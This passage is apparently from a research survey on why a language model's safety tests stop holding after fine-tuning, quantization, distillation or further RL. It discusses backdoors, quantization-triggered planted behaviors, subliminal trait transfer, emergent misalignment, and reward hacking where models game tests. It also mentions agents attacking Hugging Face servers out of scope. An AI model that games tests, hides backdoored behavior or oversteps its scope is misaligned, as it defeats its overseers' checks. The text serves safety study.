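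Scores from before the tampering did not reliably predict scores after it. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64 and its base version at 0.31, yet both ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues read samples of the responses and concluded that the base model had started lower mainly because it followed instructions badly. Similarly, the smallest models refused about as often as the large ones after tampering, but looked somewhat resistant because their answers were vaguer and less convincing.

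The five defended models did little better. The model trained with a method called CRL had a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. The model trained with a method called TAR scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but the training cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to about 18% before anyone tampered with it. Its apparent resistance also depends on the judge. With a different judge, its average score under malicious attacks was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. The project's February 2026 abstract named CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defense, but the version for a conference that August concluded that current defenses of this kind largely fail.

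An attacker can try more than 40 settings, so the true worst case may be higher than the highest score measured. It may also be a little lower, because picking the highest of many measured scores tends to overstate the worst case. The main experiments stop at models with 8 billion weights, but smaller searches brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

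### Whether lost refusals amount to harm

A model that no longer refuses isn't necessarily dangerous. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing refusals from six models and notes that lower refusal rates are necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they ignored the 10% cap. Under one attack, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

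The cap excludes models damaged this badly. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When accuracy on it fell by at least 10%, scores on four other benchmarks (for instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming) also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. So the scores above 0.74 come from models that comply with harmful requests and have kept most of their general ability.

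*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) defines dangerous capability as how often a model complies with harmful requests multiplied by how accurate it is on dangerous subjects. A model that answers 70% of questions on those subjects correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests would score 0.035. If fine-tuning raised compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score would rise to 0.63. In Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, removing the safeguards sharply increased compliance on topics related to biological weapons, while accuracy stayed about the same. Dangerous capability also grew with model size. Fine-tuning usually made the answers somewhat worse, but directly removing the refusal mechanism left their quality almost unchanged.

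However, none of these experiments measured whether a person with the modified model could do more damage than one without it. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, so confident instructions that don't work can score highly. Multiple-choice accuracy on dangerous subjects doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through a difficult project. *TamperBench* also covers only safeguards that rely on refusal, so its results provide little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

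The cap can also hide harm. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attacker may not need to preserve general ability. Someone who wants threatening messages may not care that the model has become worse at physics. When a harm requires little expertise, refusals may be the main obstacle, so losing them matters even if the model is damaged. The danger from harms that require a lot of expertise depends on the model's existing knowledge, which a developer can investigate before release with worst-case fine-tuning.

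### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has nothing to do with the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that other researchers have since found it with many datasets and model families.

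Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model, though, and it can be rare. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes two attempts to find it in open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 models, with the effect concentrated in the largest. Dickson (2025) found it in well under 1% of responses, about ten times the rate in the original models. Even 300 trials without a misaligned response would rule out only rates above about 1%, so they would not exclude a rate that low.

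Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Domingues and colleagues write that most studies reuse the small set of questions from the original paper, and that the measured rates of misalignment depend on those questions, the judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. Some tests also count a loss of ability as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates behaved badly in very different ways. A developer who retests a fine-tuned model with a single overall score could miss the kind of misbehavior that matters in its setting.

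The original model may already contain signs of how fine-tuning will change it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. This suggests that internal measurements could supplement a behavioral test. But the predictions concern particular kinds of fine-tuning and questions the researchers already had, and an outsider who modifies the model may use different fine-tuning and different questions.

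### Behavior that fine-tuning activates

Emergent misalignment is an accident of training, but someone can also plant a behavior that appears only after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained models both to resemble an ordinary model as released and to misbehave after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a version with the planted behavior answered harmful requests, before and after a user fine-tuned them on each of four harmless datasets.

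| User's fine-tuning data | Original model | Planted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted model looked slightly safer than the original. The researchers also planted a tendency to mention a brand name in Phi-2, another small model. Phi-2 mentioned the brand in 0.3% of responses as released and in 44% to 65% after fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical data. After fine-tuning on general instructions, which worked against the tendency, the rate was 0.6%. A user who checked only whether the model had improved at mathematics might never notice the brand mentions.

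Gloaguen and colleagues' results show that the method depends heavily on users' choices, although they describe it as robust to them. With Llama-3.2-1B and medical data, the planted habit appeared in 43.6% of responses under their standard settings, 8.8% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 0.4% when they used plain gradient descent. Their models had at most about 3 billion weights. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar dependence on data in a model with 8 billion weights, where fine-tuning on encyclopedia text set off a planted behavior within 100 updates but fine-tuning on programming examples hardly did.

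To defend against planted behavior, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing the model again after fine-tuning. The behavior appeared after a few hundred updates, so a user who looks for it can catch it early and with little effort. This supports the view that each finished version needs its own test, at least when the person who fine-tunes the model wants to know the result.

Retesting is less reliable when the person who fine-tuned the model wants to hide its harmful behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the phrase but 4.2% without it, close to the original model's 1.8%. A provider that retested this model with ordinary prompts would probably have passed it, because only the customer knew the phrase.

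## Compression after the test

People who run language models on their own computers often use compressed, or quantized, copies. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and that users usually check only that it is still capable. Engineers want the quantized model to behave as before, but quantization changes almost every weight slightly, which can shift the model's behavior.

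### How rounding works

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) describes the steps that the simplest quantization methods share. Each method splits the weights into blocks and sets a scale for each block from its largest weight. It then rounds every weight to the nearest of a few permitted values and stores a short code for that value. If the permitted values lie a distance *s* apart, the code for a weight *w* is *k* = round(*w*/*s*), and the running model uses *s*·*k* in place of *w*.

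With *s* = 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35, such as 0.34, gets the code 3 and comes back as 0.3. In general, all weights within *s*/2 of a permitted value round to it, and the compressed file doesn't record where in that interval each weight was. Eight bits allow 256 codes and 4 bits only 16, so the intervals are much wider at 4 bits. Some methods refine this scheme. NF4, a 4-bit method, places its values closer together near zero, where most weights are, while AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values.

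In the two-weight model, rounding can make copies with the same outputs behave differently. Rounding to whole numbers leaves the balanced copy (1, 1) unchanged but turns the lopsided copy (10, 0.1) into (10, 0). The product of the weights stays at 1 in the first copy but falls from 1 to 0 in the second, which now returns 0 for every input. Rounding changed *b* by only 0.1, but *a* multiplied that error by ten.

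Real methods fit the scale to each block, which helps unless a block contains both large and small weights. If 10 and 0.1 are in the same block, an 8-bit method with 127 evenly spaced steps on each side of zero puts its values 0.079 apart, so 0.1 becomes 0.079 and the product falls to 0.79. A 4-bit method with 7 steps on each side puts them 1.43 apart, so 0.1 becomes 0 again. Both methods leave the balanced model unchanged, and they would also leave the lopsided model unchanged if 10 and 0.1 were in separate blocks.

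Rounding can also make different models identical. The weights (1.4, 1.4) and (0.6, 0.6) have products of 1.96 and 0.36, yet both pairs round to (1, 1).

### Different models with one compressed version

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) formalize this observation in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. For a given compression method, they group all full-precision models that compress to the same result. Each weight can lie anywhere in its interval, so with *d* weights the group is a *d*-dimensional box. To prove that models in one box can behave differently, they pick an input and a weight that affects the output for that input, then move the weight within its interval. This changes the full-precision output but not the compressed model. A model that passes a test at full precision can therefore have the same compressed version as a model that fails, so the pass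 does not establish how the compressed version behaves.

The proof guarantees only that some difference exists, and the difference could be too small to notice. Experiments are needed to show whether one box can hold both a harmless model and a harmful one. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) showed that it can for image classifiers. They altered one network so that it still classified 93.2% of test images correctly at full precision but 10.0% at 8 bits, chance level for ten classes. An unaltered copy lost no accuracy at 8 bits.

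Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in language models. Their altered version of StarCoder-3b, a model for writing code, produced secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original. After 8-bit quantization, the rate fell to 2.8%. At full precision, the altered model also scored slightly higher than the original on two programming benchmarks, so a user who compared the two before compressing them would have preferred the altered one.

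Dardini and colleagues tested two English-to-Ukrainian translation models, each with a little over a billion weights, on 1,000 invented military messages. They counted how often the models swapped friend and foe, for example by translating "enemy" as "ally". They also measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, on general text.

| Model and precision | Friend-foe terms swapped | BLEU |
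|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 16-bit | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200, 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200, 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100, 16-bit | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100, 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100, 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The compression method made a large difference. In a further experiment, the researchers prepared the models for 8-bit compression and then also compressed them in other ways. NLLB-200 swapped 83.99% of the terms at 8 bits, 46.33% under the 4-bit method NF4, and about 5% under two other 4-bit methods. M2M100 swapped 86.44% at 8 bits but only about 5% to 6% under all three 4-bit methods. The number of bits therefore doesn't predict the result, and somebody who plants such a behavior without knowing which method users will choose may fail.

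These figures come from single runs on small models, and the researchers generated the messages from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Planting the behavior also lowered the full-precision BLEU score by 5 to 6 points, which a strict quality check might have caught. Still, an ordinary quality check of the compressed M2M100 could easily have missed the problem, because its BLEU score under NF4 was only about 2 points below the 16-bit score. A test of friend-foe terms would have revealed it at once, and Dardini and colleagues say that testing the exact compressed models would have exposed the behavior in all their experiments.

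### Ordinary compression

Most compressed models contain no planted behavior, and nobody has tried to exploit their rounding errors, but compression can still change how safe they are. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured quality and safety for 51 combinations of six models with different compression formats. In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.

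Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models. This pattern did not appear in any of the 22 versions with 4 or more bits in GGUF, a file format that many programs use to run models locally. No quality measure could replace a safety test, because in all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The largest models had about 7 billion weights, and language models judged the answers. When Kadadekar had a second, stronger judge relabel 11,470 answers, none of the dangerous cases changed category.

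Kaya asked whether such shifts come from the particular rounding errors or whether any disturbance of the same size would cause them. The study compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights on identical prompts. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued the reply. In the other, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts with no part of the reply supplied.

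Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. In the first test, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. In the second, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. This is not clearly an improvement, because its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

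Kaya then made six alternative versions of each of the two changed models, with errors of the same size as the real rounding errors but in a random pattern. Some shuffled the real errors among neighboring weights, and others used random noise. Individual versions shifted by several points in either direction, but the average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, compared with +6.2 and −10.3 for the real 4-bit models. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the estimated shift, though neither reversed shift was significant by itself. Halving and doubling the errors changed the shift almost in proportion.

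A first-order approximation explains this pattern. If rounding adds an error *e*ᵢ to each weight and *g*ᵢ is the slope of an output with respect to that weight, the output changes by about Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. For random errors the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average over many random versions is near zero. For one particular set of rounding errors the sum is a fixed number, which changes sign when the errors do and halves when they are halved. A test of the original model's outputs does not measure the errors, which depend on how far each weight lies from its nearest permitted value, or the slopes, which depend on the rest of the weights.

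This also helps explain why audits of compressed models contradict one another. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya found that another GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The prompts differed, so rounding errors may not fully explain the difference. But Kaya also found that two 4-bit formats affected Qwen2.5-3B differently, even with the same prompts and about the same number of bits.

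A common check that takes less computation, measuring how much less probable the compressed model makes a reference text, wouldn't have caught these shifts either. In the Llama version with half-sized errors, that measure had barely moved, but the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. The study is limited to three small models, and most of its results rest on an automatic judge. Where the author also labeled answers by hand, the estimated shift for Qwen was larger (19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33).

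Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured how compression affects a single known trait. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by another model. At 16 bits, the model named the panda as its favorite animal with a probability of about 55%, against 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences. They define the net strength of the preference at a given precision as the gap at that precision divided by the gap at 16 bits, so a net strength of 1 means no change.

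The net strength stayed close to 1 at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it depended on the compression method. Under HQQ, the probability of "panda" rose to about 64% and the net strength to about 1.3. Under NF4, they fell to about 29% and about 0.3. The sizes of the two methods' errors were within 4% of each other. When the researchers shuffled the HQQ errors within groups of 64 weights, the net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58, a wider range than the gap between the two methods. A 16-bit test therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how strongly the compressed model would show the preference.

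The preference grew under one method and mostly disappeared under the other, but the internal evidence did not predict either result. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, measured along its original direction.

Masud and Shefa also trained models on text that openly praised pandas, until the preference was about as strong as before. Its net strength varied much less across four kinds of compression in these models, from 0.98 to 1.19, compared with 0.27 to 1.40 in the models that had learned from numbers. But the open training had taken 9 updates instead of 342 and had changed the weights less, so the researchers can't say whether the type of training or the amount of change made the difference. They used one model, one harmless preference and two training runs of each kind.

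### Pruning

Another way to compress a model is pruning, which removes parts of the network. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. A tester would be unlikely to miss the damage, because the models also lost nearly all their ability to do mathematics and to call other software.

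Engineers usually repair a pruned model with a short round of fine-tuning, and the choice of data affects its refusals. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning the pruned model on data that included safety examples restored this behavior. Data without safety examples restored its other abilities about equally well, but the model then refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

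Pruning can also raise refusal rates if engineers choose which parts to remove with safety in mind. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing weights linked to unsafe answers raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2% on one benchmark. The method in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) protects the parts that refusal depends on and kept refusal rates up to 50% higher than another pruning method with the same amount of computation.

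### Testing the version that will run

Compression is one of the easiest modifications to test for in advance. Fine-tuning can produce as many models as there are datasets. But quantization with fixed settings turns given weights into exactly one model, so a developer can list the models that common methods produce and test each one before release. Kadadekar's study covered at most nine versions of each model, made with seven GGUF precisions, AWQ and GPTQ.

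The number of trials needed per version grows slowly as more compressed versions are tested. To show with 95% confidence that ten versions all fail less than 1% of the time, a tester can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. Each version then needs about 530 trials without a failure, compared with about 300 for a single model.

In Kaya's first test, the 8-bit models worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates did not shift significantly. A few changed answers therefore don't show that compression has damaged a model. A reliable comparison uses both models' overall rates on the same prompts, and it takes hundreds of prompts to detect a shift of a few points. Kaya recommends 8-bit versions, none of which shifted a rate significantly, for users with enough memory.

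For a developer that serves its own model, the list can have a single entry, the version on its servers. Even then, the weights file does not fully determine what the model computes. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* points out that many systems also round the intermediate results of the computation and the cache that holds results for earlier text. Changing the precision of either can change the outputs even if the stored weights stay the same. The developer therefore needs to test the whole running configuration, including the software that does the rounding.

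A publisher of full-precision weights has less control. It can test the common compression methods and publish its own compressed versions with their results, but it can't choose which method users apply, and new methods keep appearing. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which extends the work of Egashira and colleagues to GGUF, reports more than 100 million downloads of the programs that use the format and more than 70,000 shared models. Users who get a compressed copy from a third party may not know which settings or sample text the third party used. If the publisher planted the behavior, its test results can't be trusted, and only a test by the user or an independent party will help.

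A list of compressed versions also covers only the weights that the developer released. Many users fine-tune a model first and compress it afterwards, as Masud and Shefa did with the pandas. The modified weights round differently from the published ones, so these users need to test their compressed model even if the developer has tested the same compression method.

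## Further training by the developer

A closed model changes as its developer keeps training it, even if no outsider can fine-tune or compress it. The developer may continue from a tested checkpoint with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. It may also update a model that people already use, or train a new model on an old one's outputs (distillation). The developer can test each new version before release, but those tests have to be able to detect what the training changed. It also has to decide how far to trust old results while training continues.

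### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a model's preferences through data unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, follow the same procedure. For example, they instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that refers to cats. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without giving it the instruction, and ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

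The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and wolves, using the model's standard system prompt in both training and testing. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, depending on how many weights LoRA added, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

Cloud and colleagues supported their finding with a theorem. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize it, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions, if both started from the same weights. The idea is easiest to see in a network with a single output. Suppose both models start at θ and the teacher acquires its trait in one small step, to θ + εΔ. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the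 student's by about ε∇*f*(*x*)·Δ. If the student trains on that output with half the squared error as its loss, one gradient step changes its weights by

ηε(∇*f*(*x*)·Δ)∇*f*(*x*).

The dot product of this change with the teacher's step Δ is ηε(∇*f*(*x*)·Δ)², which is never negative, whatever the input *x*. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, such as the loss for answering "cat", Δ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. For small steps, the student's update then also lowers the loss or leaves it almost unchanged, even if *x* is a list of numbers. This is because the same slopes ∇*f*(*x*) determine both how the teacher's outputs change and how the student's weights respond. A student with different weights has different slopes, so the product can have either sign.

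In the small network with two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *a*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂), how much of a teacher's trait a student picks up can depend on the student's starting weights. A balanced teacher, with *a* = 1 and *w* = (1, 1), trains on the input (0, 1) until its output there rises from 1 to 2. This higher output is the trait. The training also raises the teacher's output for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.41. Two students then train only on (1, 0) until they also return 1.41. With infinitely small steps, a student that started with the teacher's original weights ends up returning 1.19 for (0, 1), so it has picked up part of the trait. A lopsided student, which started with *a* = 10 and *w* = (0.1, 0.1), still returns 1.00 for (0, 1), even though both students computed the same function before training and learned from the same data.

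Tang and colleagues tested how far this dependence holds in real models. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in random initial weights, order of pretraining data, or both. They trained each student on number sequences from a teacher with a favorite animal, then compared its probability of naming that animal with that of control students, which learned from a teacher without the preference.

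| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some preferences passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, so the teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point. The effect was much stronger within one model, however. The strongest results in Pythia often came from long training that also made the student worse at predicting text, so they may overstate what happens in ordinary distillation.

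Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for why the effect is so specific to one model. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so the traces it leaves in one model's numbers have little effect on another model. Adding OLMo's direction for a trait to its internal activity made OLMo worse, on average, at predicting numbers Qwen had written under the same trait.

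Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA but not when they trained all the weights, while Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained. Blank and colleagues could not produce it with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues could at a much higher learning rate. The effect also depends on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues left it empty in the test, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%, so a tester who used the wrong system prompt would have missed most of the effect.

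Developers often distill from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than its text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting weights, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This may be because the teacher's probabilities included those for "bear", even though the training text contained no animals. When the researchers left the animal names out of the loss in a related version of the method, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Any student that shares the vocabulary can learn from a raised probability for "bear", so this kind of transfer depends less on the weights.

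A developer that checks its training data for harmful content could therefore miss both routes. The same data can also affect successive checkpoints of one model differently. Training on numbers produced by teachers made from Pythia-160M's checkpoint at 85,000 updates changed later checkpoints more than it changed that one. So a safety test on one student doesn't show that the dataset is harmless for the next.

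### The order of the training data

The order of training examples can change how a model responds later, even when the examples and starting weights are the same. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has one weight, θ, and always returns θ. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on several safe examples, whose correct answer is 0, and one harmful example, whose answer *Y* is either 1 or −1. Each update moves θ a fraction η of the way to the correct answer.

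With ten safe examples and η = 0.1, the model ends at 0.1*Y* if the harmful example comes last. If it comes first, each of the ten safe updates shrinks its effect by a tenth, and the model ends at about 0.035*Y*. If an attacker then trains the model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.01, the loss, ½(θ − *Y*)², falls to 0.1 after 70 updates if the harmful example came last and 77 if it came first. Yet both models contain complete information about *Y*, because the sign of θ reveals it.

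More safe training would widen the gap only a little. A model never trained on the harmful example would need 81 updates, so no number of later safe examples can delay recovery beyond that. Unlike the rescaled models that Rosati and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper, the two models give different outputs, so an exact measurement would distinguish them. But both would pass a pass-or-fail test that counted an answer as harmful only when it was closer to *Y* than to 0.

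To test this in a real network, the researchers trained Pythia-160M on 10,500 batches of ordinary web text and inserted 2,000 updates of news classification at different points. They then froze the rest of the network and counted how many updates a final layer needed to classify news well again. The layer needed fewer updates when the news training came later, and the number dropped sharply when it came near the end. A text-generation task showed a weaker trend. The researchers did not measure whether the differently ordered models contained the same information, so that part of the argument rests on the one-weight model.

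Developers often follow risky training with safer training. This evidence suggests that the safer training will improve both the failure rate and the recovery time, but not that it will erase what the model learned from the risky training.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating

Reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes models that learned such tricks in coding environments that the company used for real training. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, a case of emergent misalignment. Safety training with chat-like prompts improved their results on chat-like tests, but they still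 misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments. In one version, they trained models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat, then on ordinary instructions, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems where all three worked. Both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, learned to cheat, but neither of the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained to be assistants, did.

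The misalignment that followed was less consistent than the cheating. Two runs of the 7-billion-weight model that differed only in random seed gave misaligned answers to 2.5% and 3.5% of the chat questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. In a scenario that tested whether the model would frame a colleague, the rates were 65% and 39%. A developer who used only the chat questions would have had little reason for concern about either run, and testing one run in the colleague scenario would have given a poor estimate for the other.

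Reward hacking doesn't account for all of these rates. A comparison model given the same reinforcement learning, but with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more misaligned. In the larger Olmo model, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared reliably but strong misalignment did not, so the finding may depend on details of Anthropic's training that outsiders can't reproduce.

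There is stronger independent evidence that, after later safety training, a model can pass some tests and still fail others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code they had trained on.

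Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect, which the researchers measured at many proportions. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% without the template and 31.2% with it. The template contains nothing harmful, and users who want machine-readable answers write similar prompts.

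Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and found that these methods often reduced misalignment on the triggering prompts as well. Safety training after a bad training episode is still useful. But tests that resemble the safety training tend to show the largest improvement, so a developer would learn more from tests that resemble the bad episode. To write those tests, the developer has to know or suspect which part of the training went wrong.

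### Whether good training survives the next round

Developers hope that a model with well-trained values will resist learning bad behavior in later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained copies to follow a short constitution that included rules to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules. They then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule.

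In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as math problems, then rewarded full answers to the math versions and penalized answers to the plain-language versions. Within 60 updates, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to new math-style requests rose from 8% to 82%. Its rate on plain requests barely changed, so a standard refusal test would have missed almost all of the increase. The models trained on the constitution reached only 60% after 60 updates, but they were about level with the original after 120. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%.

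A model trained on the constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so that rule did not cause the slower learning. The training also changed how the models explained themselves. They argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon", before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

The other experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks that the model worked on over many steps. The researchers then tested the models on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. But on short written tasks with an obvious loophole, the models trained on the constitution still cheated less than the original. A developer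 who checked only the short tasks could have concluded that the constitution training still worked.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The link to training is only a hypothesis, and the researchers deliberately rewarded behavior that a developer would normally try to prevent.

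Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of alignment training last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) reported that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for general ability. But Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that some effects of early alignment training disappeared, and Baines and colleagues (2026) erased such effects with a small share of conflicting data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that earlier safety training can increase or decrease the harmful behavior that reinforcement learning produces, depending on the design of the environment. In some settings, a good test result before further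 training therefore makes a good result afterwards more likely, but a developer can't say how much more likely without knowing what the next round will reward.

### How long a test result lasts

A model's test results can change within a single training run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models to write insecure code for 40 updates and saved a checkpoint every five. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. A developer who tested an earlier checkpoint and then trained a little longer could have released a misaligned model on the basis of a clean test result.

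Further training can also improve a model's behavior. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the 32-billion-weight Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped. A failed test of one checkpoint therefore doesn't mean that every later model will fail. But the work of Dubiński and colleagues gives developers reason to check whether a fault that disappears from ordinary tests still appears under prompts that resemble its source.

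Developers need a rule for when a changed model requires new tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, requires a set of evaluations before deployment. At other times, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after release. The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

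Testing before deployment catches changes that show up in the tests, but a developer also runs models internally before releasing them. OpenAI applies the framework to internal use in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A model still in reinforcement learning may already have access to software tools, so the interval between tests matters even if every released version passes its tests.

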